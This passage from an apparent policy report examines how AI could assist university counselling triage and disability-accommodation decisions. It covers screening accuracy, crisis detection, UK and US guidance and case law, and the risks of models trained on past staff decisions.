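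Other centres take less time. CU Boulder's *Attend a Screening* describes a session of about 30 minutes that ends with a plan, which may include workshops, group therapy, short-term individual therapy, psychiatry or a referral to an outside provider. Students who want weekly therapy will probably get the referral, since the centre's own therapists typically see each client every two to four weeks. Counsellors at Minnesota State University, Mankato have 20 minutes to consider how severe the problem is, how long it has lasted and how much support the student needs.

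Students usually get a first conversation quickly. The University of Maryland Counseling Center's *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026) says the average wait for a brief assessment stayed at or below 48 hours throughout the year. Treatment can take much longer to begin. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health found that between 2010 and 2016 centres increased resources for rapid-access services by 28% on average, while resources for routine treatment fell by 7.6%. Triage therefore largely determines who gets the scarce treatment appointments.

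Some of this sorting already happens without a clinician deciding who can wait. If a Boulder student has not finished her paperwork by the time of her online screening, the centre postpones the screening. A student who is too depressed to complete a form may therefore wait longer than one who is coping.

AI can enter the process at five points:

| Tool | What it does | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
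| Intake chat | Asks about symptoms and passes the answers on | Who completes a referral, and what the clinician knows beforehand |
| Urgency score | Ranks students who are waiting | How long each student waits |
| Crisis detection | Looks for signs of danger in messages | Whether anyone responds that night |
| Note-taking | Drafts a record of a session | What the next clinician reads |
| Wellbeing flag | Infers trouble from log-ins or missed work | Whether staff contact a student who has not asked for help |

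A clinician can check intake answers and draft notes with the student, and can read the message that set off a crisis alert. Urgency scores and wellbeing flags are harder to check because a student who has stopped logging in, for example, may be depressed or may have found a job.

### What a list of 1,035 names is worth

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, of whom 50 will attempt suicide within a year. It screens everyone with a tool that has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of those 50, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

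| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,035 students the tool flags, 40 will attempt suicide, a positive predictive value of 3.9%. The tool misses another 10 who will.

Real tools seem to miss more cases. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified only about 45% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and their specificity was about 95%. At the university above, a tool with a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95% would flag about 520 students, 23 of them correctly, and miss 27 of the 50.

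Some studies report much better results because of how they choose their samples. If researchers compare equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, half the sample are true cases, and even a mediocre tool will have a high positive predictive value. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and found that the algorithms did no better than older paper scales. Most of those scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians or the patients themselves, according to research summarised in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*.

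A larger share of a tool's flags are correct in groups where suicidal behaviour is more common. By Spittal and colleagues' figures, about 2% of people who leave hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, and a tool as good as the one in the example would be correct for about 14% of the people it flagged. Counselling-centre clients are also at higher risk than students in general, and 11.3% of those in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health's data reported a past suicide attempt. But a clinician needs to know who is at risk this week, and the share of correct flags would fall again because fewer people attempt suicide in a week than in a year.

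A clinician could use the list of 1,035 names to offer help. Ten-minute phone calls to everyone would take about 170 hours, more than a month of one person's working time. Half-hour screenings would take over 500 hours. If every flagged student became a client, the centre would need about 11 more counsellors at the average US caseload of 93 clients a year. The list doesn't show what is wrong, when a student might be in danger or what would help, so the clinician would have to find out by talking to each student.

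She should not treat a flag as a finding about the student. If the university required every flagged student to take leave, or called their parents, it would do this to 995 people who were not going to attempt suicide. Some of them would probably be less willing to ask for help afterwards.

A low score is no reason to close a case, even though only about one in 900 unflagged students will attempt suicide. That figure is an average over thousands of people, most of whom have given no cause for concern. A student who tells a counsellor that she has made a plan is no longer typical of them, and the tool may not have that information. Automation bias could lead the counsellor to give the score more weight than the student's own words. The score can also become outdated overnight if a student's circumstances change.

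### British guidance against risk scores

In *Self-harm*, a guideline first published in September 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) told clinicians not to predict suicide or repeated self-harm using risk tools, scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk. Clinicians should not use these methods to decide who gets treatment or who is discharged, either. NICE wants them to focus on what each patient needs and how to keep that patient safe.

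NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) repeats these rules and calls the continued use of static risk categories "unacceptable". It applies to all mental health practitioners in England, including independent ones, which seems to cover university counsellors. The counsellor and the student discuss what makes the student more or less safe and write a plan together, instead of using a score. One NHS trust, CHFT, has changed the screening form in its electronic records to fit the guidance. American centres do not have to follow any of these rules.

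NHS England bases its case partly on suicide figures. Every day in the UK, five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide, and four of the five had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. This shows that a low rating does not make it safe to send someone away, but the ratings could still be informative. If services rated 95% of patients as low or no risk, for example, the remaining 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, four times their share of patients.

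The guidance still allows a centre to see some students sooner than others. NHS England suggests that practitioners tell colleagues how worried they are about a student and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". This judgment about urgency also sets priorities, but it comes from a conversation, and the practitioner can explain it.

NICE also recommends that schools and other educational settings have a policy on students who self-harm and a designated lead responsible for it, and that all staff know whom to ask for support. This would help the aid officer who found the sentence about hopelessness in Dana's letter and did not know whom to call. Dana had not mentioned self-harm, but a university could easily make the designated lead responsible for letters like hers too.

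### Could prompt contact help anyway?

The tool's list may still be a good way to choose whom to phone, even though about 96% of the students on it were not going to attempt suicide. Calling all 1,035 students on the list would reach 40 of the 50 who were going to attempt suicide, while calling 1,035 students at random would reach about five. An unnecessary call does little harm, and a student who was never going to attempt suicide may still be lonely or failing her courses.

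In *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Hart, Lignou and Fazel defend risk tools on similar grounds. Services cannot treat everyone well, so clinicians already ration care by their own estimates of need and risk, which vary and can be biased. Hart and colleagues think NICE considered whether the tools are good at choosing treatment for an individual but overlooked whether the tools set priorities better than clinicians do now. They would use the tools to inform clinicians' judgment, without basing decisions on a score alone.

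Hart and colleagues' main example is age. In England, men aged 55 and over who go to an emergency department after self-harm are about six times as likely to die by suicide in the following year as men aged 15 to 24, yet older people are less often referred to specialist services. Age matters less on a campus where most students are young, though considering it could help mature students. Hart and colleagues concede that researchers have tested the tools' accuracy but not whether the tools set priorities well.

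A simulation study that Spittal and colleagues discuss gives the argument some support. It found that active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective when a tool with 95% specificity caught as few as 17% of cases. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, the figure was 36%. The pooled algorithms exceed both thresholds.

Spittal and colleagues doubt this, because a list would still leave out more than half of the people in danger, many of whom could have benefited from help. They point out that brief contact and safety planning help people who have been to hospital after self-harm, and that a hospital can offer both to all of them without a score. A counselling centre could do the same for every student who reports suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. But it could not phone all 10,000 students, so a score might still help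 find students in danger who never come in. The score would have to find them better than referrals from friends, instructors and residence staff do, since few centres choose whom to call at random.

### What trials and deployments have measured

The best-known intake chatbot is Limbic Access, which NHS Talking Therapies services in England use for people who refer themselves for anxiety or depression. As *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains, the chatbot runs on the service's website, where it collects contact details, checks eligibility and asks standard questions about symptoms. It attaches the answers to the referral so the clinician can read them before the assessment. One of its questionnaires, the PHQ-9, includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead, so someone may disclose such thoughts at night, long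 before a clinician opens the record.

*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, by Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, examined whether the chatbot brought more people to these services. The study was later published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. According to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental-health research, it used data on 129,400 patients from 14 services that adopted the chatbot and 14 that did not. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, a radio summary, reports that referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot, more than twice the increase elsewhere. They rose by 29% among ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though a large percentage increase can come from a small number of patients.

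The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. The researchers also work for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot. More importantly, a referral is only a request for help. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing whose commentary Wigmore describes, wants further research on whether better access leads to good treatment and outcomes for everyone. If a centre receives 15% more referrals and hires no extra staff, its waiting times will probably rise.

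The University of the Western Cape in South Africa has more than 25,000 students, five full-time counsellors and three part-time ones. In 2023 it introduced Wysa, a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and is available to students at any hour under a pseudonym. EDUCAUSE Review's *How the University of the Western Cape Layers a Chatbot* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 students have adopted it, averaging 7.1 sessions of about 26 minutes each. The waiting list for therapy is now longer, which the centre's director calls "a happy problem" because more students recognise that they need help.

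These usage figures don't show whether students recovered or whether those in most danger waited longer. Staff say some students use the chatbot first and then come to therapy better able to describe what they feel. That would be a benefit, particularly where seeking help carries a stigma, but the evidence comes from staff accounts.

Few randomised trials have measured outcomes. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* tested a chatbot on 60 people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. After a month, 15 of the 30 who had used it had started treatment, compared with 14 of the 30 who had not. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on starting treatment, and few of any campus service's clients would resemble its participants. According to Times Higher Education, users of Wayhaven, an AI wellness coach at a New Jersey university, reported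 less anxiety and depression in the short term.

Tests of language models on suicide risk mostly measure how a model classifies or answers a message. *Evaluation of alignment between large language models and expert clinicians in suicide risk assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots' behaviour did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings for questions between these extremes, and most students in a triage queue also fall between the extremes of risk.

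*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used conversations between a chatbot and software playing a person at risk. Clinicians rated the chatbot's replies, and so did other language models acting as judges. Depending on the model, the judges recognised 77% to 85% of the replies that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. GPT-4o's most common disagreement with clinicians was a false alarm over a reply that a clinician had rated best practice. A university could use such a judge to search chatbot logs for dangerous replies, but the judge would miss roughly one in five of them, so clinicians would have to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag.

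Laboratory tests also make these systems look better than they would in practice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers single messages, whereas a student may spend 20 minutes on her coursework before hinting that she is in danger. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds promising results in detecting suicidal thoughts, but notes that most evaluations do not report sensitivity and specificity at clinically relevant thresholds. Without those figures, a centre cannot work out how many students a tool would flag or miss.

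AI note-taking affects triage less directly. It may give counsellors more time for clients, but if a draft leaves something out and the counsellor doesn't notice, the next clinician won't know about it.

### When nobody is in the office

UCLA's triage clinicians take calls for 34 hours a week, about a fifth of the week, but the centre runs a crisis phone line at all times, as does the University of Texas at Austin. Cover is thinner elsewhere. TimelyCare's *As Student Needs Rise, Campus Counseling Centers Confront Budget and Provider Shortages* reports that 28% of institutions relied on on-call staff for emergencies only and 37% used a virtual care provider. TimelyCare sells virtual care, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

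Suppose a student, Dana, tells the aid office's chatbot at six on a Friday evening that she doesn't see why she should keep going. If the software emails the counselling centre and someone opens the message at nine on Monday, she has waited 63 hours, even though the log would record an escalation. The chatbot could instead show her a crisis number at once, connect her directly to a crisis counsellor, or alert an on-call clinician who rings her. Showing a number works for anonymous users, but Dana has to make the call. An on-call clinician can ring her without waiting for her to call, but needs to know who she is and how to reach her, and may need her location if she is in immediate danger.

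The University of the Western Cape's protocol refers high-risk Wysa users to counsellors or outside crisis services, but students can use the app without giving their names. Counsellors cannot call students who have not identified themselves, so it is up to those students to follow up on the referral.

Times Higher Education's contributors advise universities to set sensitive triggers, because missing someone in danger is far worse than a false alarm. They would not use generative AI for crisis triage at all and would have it direct students to people instead. Sensitive triggers may still produce a manageable number of alarms. If students send 50,000 messages in a 15-week term and 50 of them signal danger, a filter with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity would catch 49 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 21 would be real, but staff would receive about ten alarms a day and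 could read each message in a minute or two.

Assessing a flagged message is easier than predicting a suicide attempt within a year, although the base rate is just as low. The reviewer can see the words that triggered the flag and ask the student what she meant. A student who wrote that an essay was killing her can explain that she was exaggerating, and the false alarm does no harm.

A filter can't catch students who tell it nothing or who use a different chatbot. Harvard GSAS's *The Therapist in Your Pocket* reports that about 22% of college-age adults use AI for mental-health or emotional support, many of them presumably through general tools with no link to their university. UT Austin's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Counseling and Mental Health Support* warns students that chatbots "can't assess risk" or respond to an emergency. That warning is sound for general chatbots, but a university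 can connect its own chatbot to a crisis line, though only if it pays for someone to answer.

### What students will disclose, and to whom

Many people hide suicidal thoughts. NHS England cites shame as one reason and says that fear of being sent to hospital often stops people from speaking up. Some find software easier to talk to. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* reports that self-referral gave some participants a sense of anonymity that they could not get through a family doctor. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, distressed Americans who wanted to avoid the label of mental illness were more likely to use a chatbot, though the effects were small and the participants came from an online work platform.

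A university therefore faces a trade-off between anonymity, which may encourage students to be honest, and identification, which lets staff follow up. If students learn that certain words lead to a phone call or a visit from campus police, some will avoid those words. In the earlier example, if a quarter of the 40 students the tool would have caught hid how they felt, it would catch 30 and miss 20.

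Counsellors deal with this by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start. NHS England expects them to do so, and says the duty to share information overrides confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life. A chatbot could likewise tell the student, before she types anything, who can read the conversation and what would make them contact her. The answer may differ from what she expects, because in the United States a counsellor's treatment records are generally kept apart from ordinary education records, but the log of a chatbot run by another office may not be.

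US colleges bought Social Sentinel, a safety tool that collected information about students who had not sought help. It scanned social media posts and alerted staff to possible violence or self-harm. In 2022 the *Dallas Morning News* reported that at least 37 colleges had used it since 2015, and that some had used it to monitor student protests. The company denied that it was a surveillance tool.

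Staff could monitor protests with the software they already had, by searching for the name of a demonstration instead of signs of distress. The alerts often went to campus police, who had their own reasons to want advance notice of protests. A student who learned of this might well stop posting about her mental health, and might also distrust the next wellbeing tool her university offered. Wellbeing flags based on study data could have the same effect if, for example, a dean used them in a disciplinary case. A university can reduce this risk by sending alerts only to clinical staff, setting out the permitted purposes in writing, and having someone outside the service inspect the searches.

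### AI-therapy laws and the EU ban on emotion recognition

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI in therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public, so a company cannot offer a chatbot as a therapist. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for support such as preparing notes, but they remain responsible for the result. The client must agree in writing before software records or transcribes a session for such support.

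The Act also forbids professionals to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. On an Illinois campus, a booking assistant would be lawful, and a chat-based intake form that passed a student's answers to a counsellor unchanged probably would be too. A counsellor's use of software to infer from a student's wording that the student was suicidal would be much harder to defend legally. It is less clear how the Act applies when a dean's office that employs no therapists and says it offers no therapy runs a crisis filter on its general chatbot.

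Kentucky passed similar laws in February 2026, according to Times Higher Education. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The California law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover a chatbot that answers questions about deadlines, but it might cover one that students talk to every night about their loneliness. A company that sells one wellbeing chatbot to universities in both Illinois and California would have to comply with Illinois's restrictions on the software's role in care and California's rules on how it responds in a crisis.

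Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. A university in the EU could not use cameras to measure students' mood in lectures. The ban does not cover software that looks for signs of despair in the text of a message, but the Illinois rule would apply if a counsellor used such software.

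The Commission reads the exception narrowly. It covers therapeutic uses, which the guidelines tie to approved medical devices, and safety uses that protect life and health. It does not cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. A counselling service might therefore lawfully use an approved device to analyse a client's voice as part of treatment, but could not run the same analysis on every student who phoned to book an appointment. Even a permitted system counts as high-risk under the Act, so from December 2027 the service would also have to meet the Act's human oversight duties.

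### Testing prompt contact

The evidence favours the human-decision view on who gets care and when a case closes, mainly because a clinician can ask the student what is wrong and act on the answer. Neither software nor clinicians predict suicide well, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either. Urgency scores and wellbeing flags should have to meet the proof-first standard, because their supporters' best argument, that they set priorities better than staff do, is untested. The exceptions view is reasonable for booking, collecting questionnaires and showing a crisis number immediately, where waiting for a person's approval would only cause delay.

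Researchers could test whether prompt contact helps by having universities screen their students and randomly assign those flagged to either an early phone call or the usual service. Both groups would keep full access to counselling, and anyone who disclosed an immediate danger would get help at once. If 3.9% of flagged students would otherwise attempt suicide, detecting a one-fifth reduction in attempts would take about 8,800 students in each group, or the flagged students from about 17 universities with 10,000 students each. The researchers could learn sooner whether the calls led to appointments and less distress.

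To test whether the score itself helps, some universities would instead use staff referrals and a short symptom questionnaire to choose which students to call, making the same number of calls. If these calls reached as many students in serious distress as calls based on the score, universities could drop the score and the data collection it requires.

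## Disability support

Disability coordinators, like counsellors, learn much of what they need by talking to the student. They then have to turn the conversation into specific accommodations that teachers must provide, such as 25% more time in an examination. Universities already use AI to produce accessible course materials and to write up meetings. None seems to have published an account of using it to recommend or refuse an accommodation.

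### From a request to an accommodation plan

In the United States, a student and an institution work out an accommodation through what is called the interactive process. At the University of Cincinnati, a large public university, it starts with an online form, according to the university's *Registration*. Staff process the form in three to five business days and invite the student to meet an access coordinator. The student can attach medical records, school support plans or a professional's letter, but doesn't need any of these to begin. She needs a diagnosed disability to qualify, and the coordinator may ask for documents if her own account doesn't make clear how the disability is linked to the problem.

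At the meeting they discuss her courses, what has helped her before and what worries her. The coordinator looks for barriers, which Iowa State University distinguishes from the disability itself. A barrier arises when something about the university, such as a timed handwritten test, limits what a student with a particular condition can do. The meeting normally ends with an accommodation plan.

Under the University of Cincinnati's *Procedure for Faculty Review of Accommodation Decision*, an instructor who thinks an accommodation might conflict with what a course is meant to teach should contact the disability office's director rather than refuse the student. The director and the coordinator read the syllabus, consult the instructor and decide whether the accommodation would fundamentally alter the course or lower its standards. If it would, they look for an alternative. If they and the instructor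 can't agree, a more senior administrator reviews the case. Before the university refuses an accommodation without offering an alternative, a panel that includes teachers, disability staff and the student must consider the request and record its reasons. Disputes about common accommodations, such as extra time, go to senior staff instead.

Under the University of Cincinnati's *Procedure for Student Requested Review of Accommodation Decision*, a student who is unhappy with the result can ask for another meeting with her coordinator, who must see her within five working days. She can then go to the office's director, the senior administrator and finally the equal opportunity office. One coordinator can approve a request in a single meeting, while an outright refusal on academic grounds may take several people and several weeks.

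### The legal basis for individual assessment

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by US institutions that receive federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers public universities and most private ones. AHEAD (2026), the US association of disability professionals in higher education, explains in proposed guidance that courts and federal agencies expect institutions to consider each student's case individually under these laws. Staff work out whether the student has a disability, which barriers it creates on campus and what would address them. They may then refuse an accommodation that would fundamentally alter a course, endanger other people or impose an undue burden.

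A fixed rule can break these laws. In the 1990s Boston University required students with learning disabilities to submit tests that were no more than three years old and carried out by a licensed psychologist or a physician, according to Disability Rights Advocates, the students' lawyers. A federal district court in Massachusetts ruled on the students' challenge in *Guckenberger v. Boston University* (1997). According to Lexplug's summary of the decision, a university may not impose criteria that tend to screen out disabled students unless it shows that the criteria are necessary. A maximum age for documents would be easy to enforce with software, but it would still have to meet that standard.

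The court also required a reasoned deliberation, free of stereotypes, before a university concludes that a change would fundamentally alter a programme. Boston University's leaders had not met that standard. Jon Westling, who later became its president, had given speeches about "Somnolent Samantha", a student he had invented whose disability supposedly made her fall asleep in class. After the ruling, a faculty committee considered whether students could replace the foreign-language requirement with other courses and decided that they could not, which the court accepted. According to Lexplug's brief on the 1998 decision, courts defer to a university's academic judgment if the process was rational and not a pretext for discrimination. If a file contained only a software recommendation and a signature, the university might struggle to show that anyone had deliberated.

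In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires universities to anticipate disabled students' needs and make reasonable adjustments for them. The duty does not cover competence standards, the levels of ability that a course sets out to test. The leading case concerns Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol who had depression and social anxiety disorder. Her course required her to answer questions about laboratory work orally. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the university knew of her difficulties and had discussed assessing her in another way, but had taken no steps to do so. She died by suicide in April 2018, on the day of a laboratory conference that formed part of the assessment.

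A county court found in 2022 that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart and failed to make reasonable adjustments. The university appealed to the High Court, arguing that explaining and defending work orally was a core competency of a scientist, and lost (*University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart*, 2024). Deighton Pierce Glynn's *High Court Dismisses University of Bristol’s Appeal in Natasha Abrahart Case* reports that the judge upheld the earlier finding that the assessment's purpose was to get answers to questions, which did not have to be done face to face.

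Somebody has to examine the course to separate a competence standard from a way of testing it, because a student's medical letter contains nothing about that. 12KBW's *University of Bristol v Abrahart* recounts that the inquest heard the assessment had stayed the same because no change had been requested, either by the student or in a disability support summary. An automated system that acts only on completed requests would not have helped her either. CMS's *University’s Duties towards Disabled Student* points out that following internal rules is no defence if those rules discriminate.

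### What disability offices use AI for

The best-documented use of AI in disability support is producing accessible materials. UC Davis' *Beyond Productivity* describes a staff member who uses NotebookLM, Google's document assistant, to turn Braille documents into audio, and who also generates written descriptions of tactile chemistry maps. Disability staff from three US colleges said on a 2026 panel that AI had made describing images and converting PDFs much faster. Genio, which sells note-taking software to universities, reported the discussion in *How are Disability Services teams using AI to support students*. Students can now sometimes convert materials themselves, without waiting for a coordinator and an instructor to arrange it.

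After the University of Tennessee, Knoxville introduced an AI note-taking tool in 2022, the number of classes that needed a student volunteer to take notes fell by 85%, according to Sidorkin's *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities* (2025). The figure does not show whether the notes were as good. The head of disability services at the University of Iowa offers a suitable standard in *A university-developed notetaking platform is helping instructors* (2026): students should get notes comparable to those they would have taken if their disability had not interfered. The people who depend on these materials are often the least able to check them. A blind student, for example, cannot compare an AI description of a graph with the graph, so a sighted person should check the description if an examination depends on it.

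The accounts of administrative work are less detailed. The University of Denver uses Genio's software to summarise meetings and send the summaries to students. In *Prompt and Circumstance*, Haynes describes using ChatGPT at Kent State University to evaluate software for accessibility and draft messages. None of these accounts mentions AI summarising students' medical documents, although a coordinator could easily paste one into a chatbot.

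No documented deployment of AI to recommend or refuse accommodations in 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The closest example is case-management software from the US company Symplicity. The company's *Less Manual Work, More Meaningful Support* (2026) explains that offices can schedule automatic renewal and approval of "semester requests", which students submit each term. Nothing in the description suggests that a model judges what a student needs. Coordinators may still be asking chatbots for recommendations informally, but only a survey of disability offices would show how many do.

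Universities also seem to lack tests that would help them decide whether to allow this. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) audits how well language models include disabled people, and cites earlier studies of ability bias in ChatGPT and Gemini and of disability bias in software that rates text as negative or toxic. Such bias could affect how a model describes a student in a summary. But a coordinator would also need to know how often a model omits a limitation from a psychologist's report or recommends an accommodation that doesn't fit the course, and neither rate seems to have been published.

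### Two students with the same diagnosis

Ellen and Marcus are invented students who both have rheumatoid arthritis in their hands. Ellen studies history, and her examinations require three hours of handwriting. She types comfortably, so a computer solves the problem, and she says she doesn't need extra time.

Marcus studies chemistry and already types his written exams. He struggles with a laboratory class at eight in the morning, when his joints are stiffest and he cannot grip glassware safely. Extra time would prolong the pain. An afternoon class might be enough on most days, and on bad days an assistant could handle the glassware under his direction.

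| | Ellen | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Writing by hand for three hours | Gripping glassware early in the morning |
| Accommodation | A computer in examinations | An afternoon class, and an assistant on bad days |
| What the coordinator has to ask | Whether she can type for three hours | Whether handling glassware is an essential requirement |

The coordinator cannot settle Marcus's case without his teacher. If the class assesses whether students can design an experiment and interpret the results, Marcus can still be assessed on both with an assistant's help. If he has to demonstrate the technique himself to qualify for a profession, an assistant would be doing what the class tests. The coordinator might then look for adapted equipment that lets him perform the technique.

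A model that relied mainly on the diagnosis would probably suggest a computer and extra time for both students, because most students with arthritis in the office's records may have asked for help with written examinations. That would be close to right for Ellen but almost useless to Marcus, even though the office would record his request as successful.

### Learning from past approvals

A developer building a tool to recommend accommodations would probably train a model on the office's past decisions, because few offices have data on whether an accommodation worked. The model would learn to reproduce staff decisions, including their mistakes.

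Suppose 400 students with similar conditions asked for flexible deadlines. Half submitted a specialist's full report and half only a short letter from a family doctor. Both groups' requests were equally justified, but staff trusted the reports more. The model approves a request if staff approved most similar requests in the past.

| | Specialist's report | Doctor's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Students who asked | 200 | 200 |
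| Needed flexible deadlines | 160 | 160 |
| Approved by staff | 180 | 40 |
| Approved by the model | 200 | 0 |

The model matches 340 of the 400 past decisions, so its developer could advertise 85% agreement with experienced staff. Yet it refuses all 160 students who needed flexible deadlines and had only a letter, whereas staff refused most of them but approved up to 40. If a full report costs more than some students can afford, the model also screens them out by income, much as the document rules at Boston University could. Students who never applied because they had no report do not appear in the data.

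Approval rates are less reliable for rare combinations of conditions because they are based on few cases. Suppose an office has records of 5,000 students, of whom 1,000 have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 50 are deaf. If the two conditions are unrelated, about ten students will have both, and a single unusual decision will change their approval rate by ten percentage points. Combining the standard accommodations for each condition may not be enough for these students. A deaf student with ADHD may have to watch an interpreter for an hour without a break, a difficulty that neither extra examination time nor an interpreter addresses.

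Past decisions don't cover new kinds of request. Genio's panellists said that students now ask to use AI as an accommodation, even in courses that forbid it. Sidorkin reports that Teachers College at Columbia University tells instructors that some students may have this accommodation. A model trained on past decisions could only extrapolate from requests that look similar, such as those for spell-checkers.

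### How a summary can decide a case

Software could influence an office's decisions through summaries, even if the office never lets it recommend anything. Texas Woman's University's *Accommodation process*, a guide for disability staff, tells them to check whether each student has uploaded documents that meet the guidelines. A summary of the file, made to speed up that check, could influence the result even though summarising looks like clerical work.

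Suppose Marcus submits a four-page letter from his rheumatologist. Most of it covers his diagnosis and medication, but one sentence on the third page says he cannot grip objects reliably before noon. The summary reads "Rheumatoid arthritis, moderate; treatment ongoing; can write for short periods." A staff member who sees only the summary would conclude that the letter does not explain how his condition limits him in a laboratory. Iowa State University's *The Purpose of Documentation* lists incomplete documents among those the university does not accept, and an office with a similar rule would ask Marcus for a better letter. He would then wait a month for another appointment or give up.

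Marcus has no decision to appeal because nobody has refused him anything. An appeal might otherwise catch the mistake, since Iowa State University's *Formal Appeal of Accommodation Decisions* requires the director to review everything the student submitted.

The summary can do damage even if Marcus gets his meeting. A coordinator who expects a problem with handwriting will ask about examinations, and a first-year student may not realise that a laboratory class can be adapted. She would be more likely to find out about any problems in the laboratory if she read the letter herself or asked him about a normal week before looking at the summary. AHEAD's proposed guidance offers some protection, because it says that a lack of documents should not stop a student from discussing their needs with the office.

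### The case for more automation

Students also lose out when they wait for a specialist. Brandon University in Canada says in *New Students to SAS* that the wait for a first meeting is three to four weeks, which is about a quarter of a 13-week term. Iowa State does not apply accommodations to past examinations, so a student who fails a test while waiting cannot have the result reconsidered on that ground. Demand also keeps rising. The number of students registered with the University of Glasgow's disability service rose from 2,584 in 2020–21 to 5,155 in 2025–26.

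Evidence of a disability can also be expensive. Iowa State University's *FAQ for Students* says the office does not pay for medical or diagnostic evaluations. AHEAD recognises that money, insurance, transport and language can keep students from getting documents, and it recommends provisional accommodations when the missing document is likely to support the request.

Decisions about accommodations depend on where a student enrols. Iowa State will not accept a diagnosis as the only justification for an accommodation. Austin Community College's *Disability Documentation Guidelines* (2026) lets staff consider a student's own account if she has no documents, and they may approve accommodations conditionally. Two coordinators in the same office may also disagree, though figures on how often are hard to find. Students and teachers at the University of Toronto have asked for a clearer explanation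 of how staff reach these decisions. A published rule would make decisions more consistent and easier to explain.

Universities could fix some of this without software. *Grounded Practice*, a handout from AHEAD, treats meetings held only because a policy requires them as unnecessary burdens, along with demands for outside documents when the disability and the barrier are already apparent. A university that gave every student ample time in examinations would have to decide fewer requests for extra time.

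### Automatic approval and human refusal

The strongest proposal for automation lets software approve routine requests but not refuse any. A student who asks for something on a published list gets it immediately, and a specialist reviews every other request. This would extend Cincinnati's current practice, which requires more people to refuse a request outright than to approve it.

The University of Glasgow's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a similar plan but doesn't mention AI. All disabled students will get 25% extra time in assessments, flexible coursework deadlines and, where appropriate, a computer in examinations, without having to see an adviser. Students with straightforward additional needs can submit a request with supporting documents. Others get an appointment, and those with complex needs get a named adviser for as long as they need one.

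Software could save staff a lot of time. An office that spends half an hour on each of 1,000 requests uses 500 hours. If software approves 700 of them, staff can spend an hour and 40 minutes on each of the remaining 300, provided that the university does not cut their posts. In Britain, a university would probably have to ask students for explicit consent first, because the law limits automated decisions that use health data.

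The main danger is that a student is approved for some support while another need goes unnoticed. Marcus would get extra time and a computer on the day he applied, and his case would look finished. Natasha Abrahart had difficulty speaking in assessments, and extra time would not have removed it. The approval letter should therefore ask whether the student faces any other barriers and offer a meeting, and staff should contact students again a few weeks into term.

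Automatic approval also skips the specialist's usual check that a student needs the accommodation. *Make Confident Decisions*, another AHEAD handout, advises staff to approve an accommodation if it is both necessary and reasonable. An institution that automatically approves the items on a list decides in advance that they are reasonable and assumes that anyone who asks for one needs it. Allowing a computer in an essay examination does little harm if the student didn't need it. But extra time gives such a student an advantage in a test where most students run out of time, and if teachers come to doubt the list, they may resist accommodations in general. Flexible deadlines can also clash with a course in which students must hand in results before the next experiment. Teachers would have to identify such courses before term and give reasons that the disability office can check.

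Specialists might give the remaining requests a worse hearing than before. If they know that software has already approved every easy case, they may expect to refuse the rest. If requests outside the list wait for weeks, the delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. AHEAD's provisional accommodations would help, since the student could have the most plausible accommodation until a specialist decides.

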